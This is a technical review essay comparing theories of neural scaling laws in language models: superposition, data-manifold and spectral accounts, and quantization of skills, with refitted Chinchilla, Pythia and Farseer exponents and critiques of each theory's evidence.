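For Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, these coefficients give a width term of 0.047, a depth term of 0.037 and a data term of 0.097. Adding the fitted floor of 1.785 gives a total of 1.97, the same as in the refitted three-term formula. Separating depth from width also reduces the loss that superposition has to explain, but the width coefficient of 381 is still about ten times the largest value that random overlaps between token vectors at the head could produce.

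The Pythia fit is the weakest. Liu and Gore first extrapolated each model's loss to unlimited training, then fitted three numbers to the six largest models. They admit that the width and depth results are less conclusive than the time law because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The extrapolation is also long. By their coefficients, the training term is still about 0.33 at the end of Pythia's training, three times the width term of the largest model, so a small error in the time law could noticeably change the width and depth coefficients.

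Farseer's models all have nearly the same ratio of width to depth, so they can test the law for parameter count but not the separate laws for width and depth.

### How much do fixed exponents prove?

A good fit with fixed exponents shows that the formula is compatible with the data, but other exponents might fit just as well, because the coefficients and the floor can absorb part of a mismatch. The quoted errors on the coefficients are also valid only if the exponents are exactly right. Fits that leave the exponents free are more informative.

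| Runs | Number used | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Size exponent | Data exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, without the 40 highest losses | 203 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, without the 10 smallest data sets | 235 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, without the 80 highest losses | 324 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

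All the values are near the theoretical ones, but several differ from them by more than their error bars. The width exponent of 0.87 is about two standard errors below 1, and Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. The choice of runs also affects the exponents. The two Chinchilla fits use mostly the same runs, but their data exponents are four standard errors apart.

The formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, which is a reason to exclude some runs. However, in *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore chose how many runs to exclude by minimizing the standard errors of the fit, which favours the subset on which the formula works best. Predicting the losses of larger models not used in the fit would be a stricter test.

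The size exponent alone reveals little about width and depth. If the exponents for width and depth are α_m and α_ℓ, the size exponent at the best shape is given by

1/α_N = 2/α_m + 1/α_ℓ

Exponents of 1 and 1 give 1/3, but exponents of 1.2 and 0.7 give 0.32, which would be hard to distinguish from 1/3 in real data. The compute law is not an independent check, because Liu and Gore located the best model size at each compute budget with a curve that already contained the one-third exponents. The compute fits do look excellent, with the best size growing as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer.

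The coefficients are also sensitive to how the fit represents model size. When Liu and Gore fitted the Chinchilla runs using parameter count instead of width and depth, they got a c_N of 374, compared with 327 from the separate width and depth coefficients. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, so it drops from 36 to about 24.

### Does the formula predict the right shape?

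With the Chinchilla coefficients, the best model is 64 times as wide as it is deep. The optimum is flat. If a model's ratio is x times the best one, its size-dependent loss is larger than the minimum by a factor of

(2/3)/x^(1/3) + (1/3)x^(2/3)

Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of the reducible loss. The factor above gives a slightly larger increase, about 7% at either end of that range, but this is still small. Liu and Gore use the small size of the increase to explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly matters.

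However, it does not explain their comparison of a 6-layer model with a 48-layer one. The 6-layer model has a ratio of 715, far outside the flat range. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the size-dependent loss should be 0.59 for the 6-layer model and 0.30 for the 48-layer model. That difference of 0.29 is more than a tenth of the total loss, but the measured gap is at most 3%. The coefficients may differ for Kaplan and colleagues' data, and the 1/ℓ scaling may not hold for such shallow models. Still, the formula overestimates how much having few layers raises the loss here.

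In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on text split into bytes, using 152 shapes across twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. They reasoned that the 1/m law cannot determine the best shape, because widening a model at a fixed size removes layers. So they looked for a measure of overlap that covers the whole network rather than one hidden layer.

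Their measure uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output changes with each input. They average JᵀJ over many inputs and define F as the square root of the sum of the average's squared entries. F is large when the outputs are sensitive to the inputs and when different inputs produce similar responses, which they call gradient superposition. They claim that better shapes amplify errors less and should therefore have a smaller F.

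In a toy autoencoder, test loss and F rose and fell together as the training set grew, with a correlation of 0.98. Sun and colleagues derived an explanation for linear regression, where fitting noise along poorly constrained directions creates large coefficients that add the same amount to the expected prediction error and to F.

In the language models, shapes with lower loss also had lower F at every budget from 10 million parameters upward, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. These results support using F to describe good shapes in the larger models tested, but they do not show that lowering F lowers the loss. F also combines the strength of responses with their overlap, so it does not measure the interference in the 1/m law.

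The best model shapes challenge the combined law more directly. Sun and colleagues found that the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count and the best width as about the 0.27 power, whereas the combined law predicts 1/3 for both. The best ratio of width to depth therefore fell as their models grew. However, the combined law is meant for large models, and their largest had only 50 million parameters. They also used a single training recipe. The results show that a constant ratio does not hold at small sizes, but leave open whether it holds at large ones.

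### What superposition does to training speed

The time law above does not involve superposition. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether superposition changes how fast a network learns. Its toy model has 1,024 sparse features. The frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i^a, so a is another name for the data exponent. The target output for feature i is the feature's strength multiplied by 1/i^b, which makes later features less important. Training minimizes squared error on fresh data.

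Without superposition, the network has one dimension per feature and learns a separate weight s_i for each. The weight starts at zero and should reach 1/i^b. Gradient descent closes the gap at a rate λ_i proportional to the feature's frequency:

ds_i/dt = λ_i (1/i^b − s_i), with λ_i ∝ 1/i^a

The remaining gap is therefore e^(−λ_i t)/i^b. A feature's loss is its frequency multiplied by the squared gap, so

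L(t) ∝ Σ_i e^(−2λ_i t)/i^(a+2b)

At time t, the network has learned the features for which λ_i t is well above 1, which means those up to about i_c ∝ t^(1/a). It has barely started on the rest. As long as i_c is much smaller than the number of features, the loss is roughly the sum over the unlearned ones:

L(t) ∝ ∫_{i_c}^∞ i^(−(a+2b)) di ∝ i_c^(−(a+2b−1)) ∝ t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

The training exponent is thus (a + 2b − 1)/a, if a + 2b > 1. The loss is again a tail sum, as in weak superposition, but its boundary advances with training time instead of width. When all features are equally important (b = 0), the exponent is 1 − 1/a, the same expression that Kühn and colleagues found for tasks of unequal frequency. This exponent is 0.09 for a = 1.1 and 0.5 for a = 2. The trained networks matched the formula closely.

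To add superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network learned a transformation in this smaller space, then mapped the result back to the full feature space with the transpose of the same matrix, a bias and a ReLU. With superposition, the training exponent was about 1 for every combination of a and b they tried. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, that is more than ten times the exponent without superposition. The gain depends on b, and at b = 0.5 it disappears because the formula already gives an exponent of 1 without superposition for every a.

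Chen and colleagues attribute the change to parallel learning. Without superposition, the network learns features one after another, and after 1,000 units of training time it had learned only about the first 400. Random compression mixes frequent and rare features in every hidden dimension, so each dimension receives a similar training signal. With this compression, the losses of all the features fell together in their experiments.

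A linear version of the model supports part of this explanation. With many random feature vectors, the average signal has the same strength in every direction of the hidden space, so everything is learned at one rate regardless of a and b. But a single rate produces exponential decay, not a power law. The exponent of 1 is an empirical result that appeared only in experiments with the ReLU and the bias, and Chen and colleagues describe its origin as "mostly elusive". The exponent stayed close to 1, between 0.99 and 1.08, when they also trained the compression matrix.

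The faster learning is temporary, since a narrow network eventually reaches a floor set by its width. In these models the floor fell with a width exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. The finite number of features may explain much of the excess over 1. When n is 1,024, the factor (n − m)/m from the bound on squared overlaps falls with an average exponent of 1.24 between widths of 32 and 512.

An exponent of 1 for training time is three times the 1/3 that Liu and colleagues found in language models. The toy models have different limits. Chen and colleagues used squared error and no softmax, while the one-third law comes from a softmax that has to produce peaked distributions. If a language model's loss had one term of each kind, the 1/t term would shrink faster, so late training would follow the one-third law. Superposition could then speed up the middle of training without changing the final exponent.

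Liu and Gore respond in *Neural Scaling Universality* that there may be several universality classes, each with its own fixed exponents, and they cite Chen and colleagues' result as preliminary evidence. They also suggest that exponents predicted from language statistics may describe an earlier stage of training. This removes the contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a new class can accommodate almost any exponent. Liu and Gore say that the boundaries between classes are still unknown. Until someone can predict a model's class from its design and data, the evidence for the one-third law in language models consists mainly of the measured exponents and the growth of attention scores.

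## Data-manifold theories: loss from limited resolution

An older explanation of scaling laws is based on the shape of the data. Many kinds of data vary in far fewer independent ways than they have input numbers. For example, a photograph of a chair has thousands of pixels, but if only the camera moves, a few numbers describe every possible picture. The pictures then lie near a low-dimensional surface, called a data manifold, in the space of all images. The manifold's number of dimensions, d, is called the intrinsic dimension. In this account, larger networks have lower losses because they divide the surface into smaller regions, and d determines how fast the loss falls with network size.

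### From smaller regions to a power law

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the exponent from a simple approximation problem. In this problem, the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube, and a network with N parameters has to approximate a smooth function on it.

- Divide the cube into about N smaller cubes. Each has sides of length s = 1/N^(1/d).
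- Approximate the function by a linear one in each small cube. This can match the function's value and slope at the centre but not its curvature, so the error is proportional to s².
- The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which gives L ∝ 1/N^(4/d).

The size exponent is therefore

α_N ≈ 4/d

If the approximation were constant within each small cube, the error would be proportional to s and the exponent would be only 2/d. Sharma and Kaplan use the linear version because ReLU networks compute piecewise-linear functions. Such a network can have many more than N linear pieces, but N parameters cannot set them all independently. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because, near the true distribution, the excess over the irreducible loss grows as the square of the error.

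| Intrinsic dimension d | Size exponent 4/d | Growth in N that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| 12 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 50 | 0.08 | about 5,800 times |
| 90 | 0.04 | about 6 million times |

Halving the side of every region in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many parameters. In 50 dimensions that is about 10¹⁵ times as many, so even a millionfold increase in model size changes the resolution by less than a factor of two. Sharma and Kaplan use this to explain why the power law holds over such a wide range of sizes.

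The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 corresponds to a manifold of dimension d ≈ 11. Since N grows with width as m^2.52 in those models, the theory predicts a width exponent of about 10/d, or 0.9. The exponents measured on language models therefore fit an 11-dimensional manifold as well as they fit superposition. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to measure d without using the loss curve.

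### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer. Their main method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability 1/μ^d. For μ = 2, this happens for a quarter of the points in two dimensions but only one in 4,096 in 12 dimensions. In tests on artificial data, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions. Above that, it usually underestimated d.

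The theory's predictions matched experiments well when the experimenters controlled the data. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 input variables, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them on unlimited data. The measured dimension was close to 4/α_N for both squared error and cross-entropy. With a teacher of dimension about 7, replacing squared error with the p-th power of the error changed the exponent to roughly 2p/d, as the theory predicts.

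The formula gives only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests. To show this, Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of two teachers, which had separate inputs and measured dimensions of 2.98 and 5.31. The dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the prediction from the larger dimension alone. The student could learn each part separately, so the harder part determined how fast the loss fell.

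For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 4/α_N matched the measured dimension well, although even the smallest networks had a gap between training and test loss. On three other image collections, the loss curves were less clearly power laws.

The prediction was least accurate for language. Sharma and Kaplan took 10,000 activation vectors from a 117-million-parameter GPT model, each from the last token of a different text, and found a dimension above 90 in every layer except the first. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of only about 53. The measured dimensions satisfy the lower bound, but Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that they are far from equality.

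The gap is even larger with the Chinchilla exponent, which, like the theory, describes the reducible loss. That exponent implies a dimension of 11, about an eighth of the measured dimension. If the formula held exactly, a dimension of 90 would give a size exponent of only 0.04.

Sharma and Kaplan offer several possible reasons for the mismatch. When they used 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead of separate texts, the estimated dimension was only about 7, so one number may not describe text at all scales. They also suggest that attention and residual connections may superimpose several manifolds in the same activations, which would inflate the measured dimension. If so, superposition would distort this test of the manifold theory. But the theory allows any exponent above 4/d, so a measured dimension that is too high cannot refute it, and only one well below 4/α_N could.

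### Two sources of power laws

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of training data. If D examples lie at random on a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to 1/D^(1/d). A network that interpolates linearly between examples then has a loss proportional to 1/D^(4/d). The exponents for model size and data should therefore be equal, and the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.348 and 0.366 agree within their errors. The combined width, depth and time law also predicts equal exponents, both 1/3, so this agreement does not favour the manifold theory over it.

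Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling resolution-limited. They contrast it with variance-limited scaling, in which the loss comes from random fluctuations.

| What grows | What is held fixed | Kind of scaling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Practically unlimited data | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |
| Amount of data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |
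| Width | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Amount of data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |

In their resolution-limited experiments, the exponent depended on the inputs. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly affected it, while merging the classes of a similar dataset into broader categories had no visible effect. The data exponent was close to 4/d in teacher-student tests, but they describe the relation as "less clear" on standard image datasets.

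Variance-limited scaling needs no manifold. Suppose that networks of increasing width m train on the same small dataset from random starting weights. Their predictions approach a well-defined limit, and at finite width each prediction differs from it by a random amount δ with a variance proportional to 1/m. If f is the limiting prediction, the loss is approximately

L(f + δ) ≈ L(f) + L′(f)δ + ½L″(f)δ²

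Positive and negative deviations largely cancel in the linear term, so that term contributes at most order 1/m. The average of δ² is proportional to 1/m, so the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to 1/m.

To test this, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with widths from 64 to 11,585 on only 100 examples. They subtracted the loss expected at infinite width and averaged over 50 random starts. The exponent was close to 1 across different architectures, datasets and loss functions.

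An exponent of 1 is therefore not enough to show that superposition is the cause. Both explanations involve a squared error with an average size of 1/m, but in the variance-limited case the error comes from the random starting weights, and the loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network trained on the same small dataset. The error in strong superposition comes from interference, which remains even with unlimited data.

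### Does averaging explain the width law in language models?

Liu and colleagues attribute the variance-limited 1/m law to widening a model while its dataset stays fixed. They also discuss a related theory in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so their errors average out. They say this theory applies to overparameterized models, which have more parameters than their data require, and may be less relevant to language models. The same objection applies to the experiment with 100 examples, whereas Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter.

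The reply is reasonable but incomplete. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds of scaling can appear in the same set of models. In the linear models it analyses, the exponent for the resource that limits performance depends on the data, while the exponent for the other resource is 1.

Training time can be the limiting resource too. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solve a model in which size, data and training time all vary. Early in training, a network of limited size has an excess loss proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of features it can use. This law does not require a small dataset. Late in training, the exponent depends on the task.

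Training usually stops while a language model's loss is still falling, so plentiful data alone cannot rule out this kind of averaging. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the size and data terms are about equal at Chinchilla's scale. Model size and data therefore both contribute substantially to the loss, and neither of the simple limits clearly applies.

If random fluctuations caused most of the loss, averaging the predictions of several small networks should work nearly as well as using one large network. Bordelon and colleagues cite experiments on large datasets in which such averaging helped less than increasing model size, which is some evidence against fluctuations as the main cause. In their own model, averaging removes the fluctuations, but each small network still misses parts of the target that only a larger one can learn.

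### From manifolds to spectra

The resolution argument has a more exact counterpart in linear models with fixed features. Such a model computes N features of the input and learns only how to weight them. In the simplest case, the features are random functions. The covariance matrix of a large pool of these features has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, in decreasing order. Each eigenvalue measures how much the data vary along one direction, and together they are called the spectrum.

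If the spectrum follows a power law, λ_i ∝ 1/i^α′, a model with N features captures roughly the N largest directions and misses the rest. When the target depends equally on all of them, the loss is approximately

L ∝ Σ_{i>N} 1/i^α′ ∝ 1/N^(α′−1)

for α′ above 1. The exponent is the spectral exponent minus one, as in the tail sum for weak superposition, with directions of variation in place of features.

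The manifold's dimension limits how slowly the spectrum can fall. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of smooth waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). If the function that relates pairs of inputs (the kernel) has t continuous derivatives, a wave of frequency k has an eigenvalue of at most about 1/k^(d+t), or 1/n^(1+t/d) in terms of n. Bahri and colleagues argue that typical kernels reach this bound, which gives a loss exponent of t/d. For t = 4, this equals the 4/d from the region argument.

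In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) looked for such spectra in real data. The eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images and of embedded Wikipedia text both followed approximate power laws from about the tenth eigenvalue onward, with no gap separating useful directions from noise. Passing the images through a random layer with a ReLU extended the power law beyond the number of input dimensions, which a purely linear layer could not do.

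In their solvable model, the data come from M underlying features, and the power law requires M to be much larger than both the number of model features and the number of training examples. Once both numbers exceed M, the loss drops to zero if the labels have no noise. This resembles the superposition model, where the width-dependent loss disappears once every feature has its own dimension.

Maloney and colleagues distinguish M from the intrinsic dimension. In simulations, the nearest-neighbour dimension did not change with M but fell as the spectrum became steeper. Their fit gave d ≈ 12/(α′−1). The corresponding loss exponent is still inversely proportional to d, but is about 12/d rather than 4/d.

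A spectrum alone also doesn't determine the loss. Maloney and colleagues passed artificial data through a ReLU layer, which extended the data's spectrum, but the loss still stopped improving once the number of examples reached the number of inputs. The new directions contained no useful information about the target. On handwritten digits, the loss kept falling beyond that point.

Bordelon and colleagues account for this by giving the target its own exponent. If the spectrum falls as 1/k^b and the target's variance along direction k falls as 1/k^a, the final loss usually has a size exponent of a − 1 and a training-time exponent of (a − 1)/b. Chen and colleagues found a formula of the same form for training without superposition.

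For an image network, the measured values a − 1 = 0.15 and b = 2 predicted that the loss would fall as compute to the power −0.05. This prediction matched the results well for a version of the network with its initial features fixed. Networks that learned new features had substantially different exponents and improved faster. The spectrum at the start of training therefore does not predict the exponent of a network that learns new features, as language models do.

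### Superposition as a change of spectrum

Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their result to these models through the spectral exponent α′. Without superposition, α′ equals the data exponent α. With strong superposition, α′ differs from α and depends on the network as well as the data. A width exponent of 1 would correspond to an effective α′ of 2, even if all features were equally common.

This restates the result in terms of spectra but does not explain why α′ should be 2. To test the connection, researchers could measure the spectra of trained toy networks in both regimes and check whether α′ − 1 matches the width exponent. They would also need to measure how the target is spread over the directions, because the eigenvalues alone are not enough.

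The model of Bordelon and colleagues shows that overlap alone cannot produce the change. It compresses many features into N dimensions with a random matrix, so the feature vectors overlap much as they do in superposition. But its readout is linear, and the final loss still follows the tail of the spectrum. The toy model of superposition also has a ReLU and biases, which suppress most of the interference.

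### Evidence from language since 2025

Recent work has continued to explore the manifold idea for language models but has not confirmed the 4/d formula. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes that it is unclear how these theories apply to language models.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that the intrinsic dimension sets a lower bound on the exponents. It also argues that the Chinchilla exponent matters only for relatively small datasets, unless the constant part of the loss is unrealistically small. But the manifold theory concerns the loss above that constant, so a small exponent for the total loss is weak evidence of a high-dimensional manifold.

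*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives an exponent of 2/d and uses it to infer dimensions from published scaling curves. For the refitted Chinchilla exponent, this formula gives about 6 dimensions, half the value from 4/d. The paper treats these as order-of-magnitude estimates, because optimization and data coverage also affect the exponents. These dimensions cannot test the theory, since they are calculated from the exponents it is supposed to explain.

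A more direct approach is to measure the dimension and the exponents in the same models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) does this for language models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks. Model scaling and data scaling gave estimates of one of the theory's parameters that did not match exactly. According to the paper, this is expected because the two kinds of scaling involve different parts of the error. The data-scaling runs used at most 800,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about models trained on billions.

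The strongest challenge on the data side predicts an exponent from text without using a manifold. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of modern language models on natural text. Their own prediction uses two measurable properties of a text collection:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as 1/n^β. In a dataset of P tokens, random error hides correlations smaller than about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).
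- As a reader sees more preceding tokens, the next one becomes easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to 1/n^γ.

Substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/P^(γ/(2β)). More data helps because it lets the model use longer contexts. The derivation assumes the model learns to use shorter contexts well before it can use longer ones.

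Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on synthetic short stories and on Wikipedia articles. The measured exponents agreed well with the predictions, especially for models with long contexts. When they used β and γ to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths, the curves nearly coincided, which tests the theory on more than a single slope.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, and different architectures gave consistent values for the stories. The prediction therefore depends partly on trained networks, but none of its parameters are fitted to the scaling curve itself. It explains the data exponent in these experiments without assuming a manifold. It does not predict how the loss falls with parameter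 count or width, because they studied only models limited by data.

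## Quantization theories: skills learned in order of frequency

Quantization theories treat knowledge as separate items, each of which a network either has or lacks. A language model might need one item to predict "time" after "Once upon a" and another to continue a numbered list. In these theories, larger networks have lower loss because they have learned more items, starting with the most useful ones. In the data-manifold account, by contrast, a larger network approximates one smooth function more finely.

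### A learner that only memorizes

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner of this kind. Each training example is an item i, which appears with probability p_i, together with its label. The learner stores every example, so it makes an error only when the next item is new. After D examples, the probability that item i has not yet appeared is (1 − p_i)^D. The expected error is therefore

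ε = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^D

Suppose that p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. After D examples, the learner has almost certainly seen every item whose probability is well above 1/D. These are the items up to a rank of about D^(1/α). The error is roughly the total frequency of the rest:

ε ∝ 1/(D^(1/α))^(α−1) = 1/D^((α−1)/α)

With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Hutter writes the frequency as 1/i^(α+1), so his α is one less than the α used here, and his formula for the same exponent is α/(α+1).

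Hutter wanted to explain exponents below 1/2. Models with a fixed, finite number of parameters usually have an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the error measure. He conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which his infinite list of items provides.

Error can fall as a power law in the amount of data, D, even when frequencies do not follow a power law. When frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error of Hutter's learner is proportional to 1/D, although most measured exponents are much smaller than 1. In weak superposition, by contrast, loss fell exponentially with width when frequencies were exponential.

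### From items to quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied this idea to skills and extended it to model size. They use the word "quantum" for an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or an algorithm, and make three assumptions:

- Many prediction problems break down into quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
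- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, p_i ∝ 1/i^α.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one quantum. The average loss is a if the network has learned that quantum and b if it has not. A network that has learned the K most frequent quanta then has the loss

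L = a + (b − a) Σ_{i>K} p_i

For α above 1, the sum is proportional to 1/K^(α−1). The irreducible loss is a, and the reducible loss is a power law in the number of learned quanta. If the loss from a missing quantum is −ln p_i instead of a fixed amount, so that it is higher for rarer quanta, the power law gains a factor that grows as ln K.

To get a scaling law, one needs to know how K depends on the resource that limits learning:

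- **Parameters.** If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about N/C quanta. The size exponent is then α_N = α − 1.
- **Data.** If the training set must contain τ examples of a quantum, the last one learned satisfies D·p_K = τ. This gives K ∝ (D/τ)^(1/α) and an exponent for data of (α − 1)/α.
- **Training steps.** If the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_i, the exponent is again (α − 1)/α, which Chen and colleagues also found for training without superposition.

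Hutter's learner corresponds to τ = 1. With a larger threshold, the curve is less noisy because it no longer depends on whether a rare item happened to appear once. Michaud and colleagues, like Hutter, write the frequency exponent as α + 1, so their scaling exponents are α and α/(α+1).

| α | Size exponent α − 1 | Exponent for data (α − 1)/α |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
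| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The theory predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, with α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, were slightly closer to this relation than to α_D = α_N. But they considered the published exponents as a whole too messy to show which relation holds.

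The refitted Chinchilla exponents count against the relation. A size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the refit gives 0.366, more than four standard errors higher. The Farseer runs deviate in the same direction, with exponents of 0.30 for size and 0.349 for data. Michaud and colleagues mention a possible reason. In their model, parameters and data limit the number of quanta independently, but in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

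### A test on data made of separate tasks

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and 100 random task bits. The active control bit selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.4.

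The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat, then dropped sharply once the network had enough neurons, data or training time. Networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. Because the drops came at different points, the average loss over all subtasks approximately followed a smooth power law.

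The exponents matched less well. The size exponent was below the prediction when frequencies fell gently and above it when they fell steeply. At α = 1.4, the exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Michaud and colleagues found that learning time grew only as 1/p_i^0.81, so networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. Correcting for this raises the prediction to 0.35.

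The finite number of subtasks probably explains much of the remaining gap. With 500 subtasks, the total frequency of the unlearned ones falls with an average exponent of about 0.6, rather than 0.4, as the number learned rises from 10 to 100. The exponent for data was also higher than predicted for small α, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to stopping training before the networks had learned every subtask they could. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/α), as predicted.

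These subtasks are independent by construction, while real skills may build on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data generated by several levels of nested rules. In the basic version of that model, the learning curve is S-shaped instead of a power law, and it drops at a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of levels. Results for independent items with power-law frequencies therefore may not apply when items depend on one another, a limitation that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

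### Single-token losses in Pythia

If language models learn quanta one by one, the loss on a single token should sometimes drop suddenly as models grow. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

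Tokens with losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000. The losses showed no sign of the two separate groups, solved and unsolved, that appeared in the parity data.

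Some tokens did show a sudden drop at one model size, but most improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call a token "monogenic" if its prediction depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on many, by analogy with genetic traits. Many small steps can look like a smooth decline, so gradual improvement on polygenic tokens is consistent with discrete learning. But almost any smooth curve could be a sum of enough small steps, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The sudden drops are also inconclusive, because there was only one training run per model size and some drops could be noise.

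### Clusters of similar gradients

The theory also needs evidence about how often models use each quantum. Michaud and colleagues looked for it in gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to improve a given prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of a network, their gradients should point in similar directions.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could copy from earlier in the text, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

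If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The measured model-size exponent of 0.083 implies α = 1.083, and the slope for the clusters was about 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in this slope at 0.2 or more, so they regard the two values as compatible.

This agreement is weak evidence. On the parity data, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, an error twice as large as the gap between the measured 1.24 and the predicted value. The exponent of 0.083 also describes the total loss, while the theory concerns the loss above the floor. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, α should be about 1.35, and the measured 1.24 is compatible with that too.

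Another difficulty is that the clusters contain only tokens that a model with 19 million parameters already predicted almost perfectly. They therefore cannot show how often text requires the quanta that this model had not learned, and those quanta determine how the loss falls as models grow beyond that size.

### The same sum as weak superposition

Weak superposition and quantization lead to the same mathematics. In both, the network learns the most frequent entries in a list, and the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the entries it doesn't learn. However, a quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, while a feature takes up one dimension of the hidden state.

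This difference changes the α needed to match a measured exponent. In the Chinchilla models, N grows as m^2.52, so the number of quanta grows much faster with width than the number of features does.

| | Quantization | Weak superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Entries learned | N/C | m |
| Size exponent | α − 1 | (α − 1)/2.52 |
| Width exponent | 2.52(α − 1) | α − 1 |
| α required for a size exponent of 0.348 | 1.35 | 1.88 |

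*Effective Frontiers* (2026) builds a general theory on this common structure. It ranks patterns by frequency and defines a frontier, the rank that a network can reach with a given amount of model capacity, data or training. The reducible loss follows from the total frequency beyond the frontier, so deriving a scaling law means finding how the frontier moves. In strong superposition, the network represents every feature with an error of order 1/m, so there is no such frontier, and widening the network lowers the loss on common and rare features together.

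The entries cannot simply be tokens in either theory, because token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which the sum falls linearly with the logarithm of the number learned. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) similarly relies on word frequencies falling steeply enough that their normalizing constant stays finite as the vocabulary grows, which makes the leading-order law independent of vocabulary size. At α = 1, the constant keeps growing with the vocabulary.

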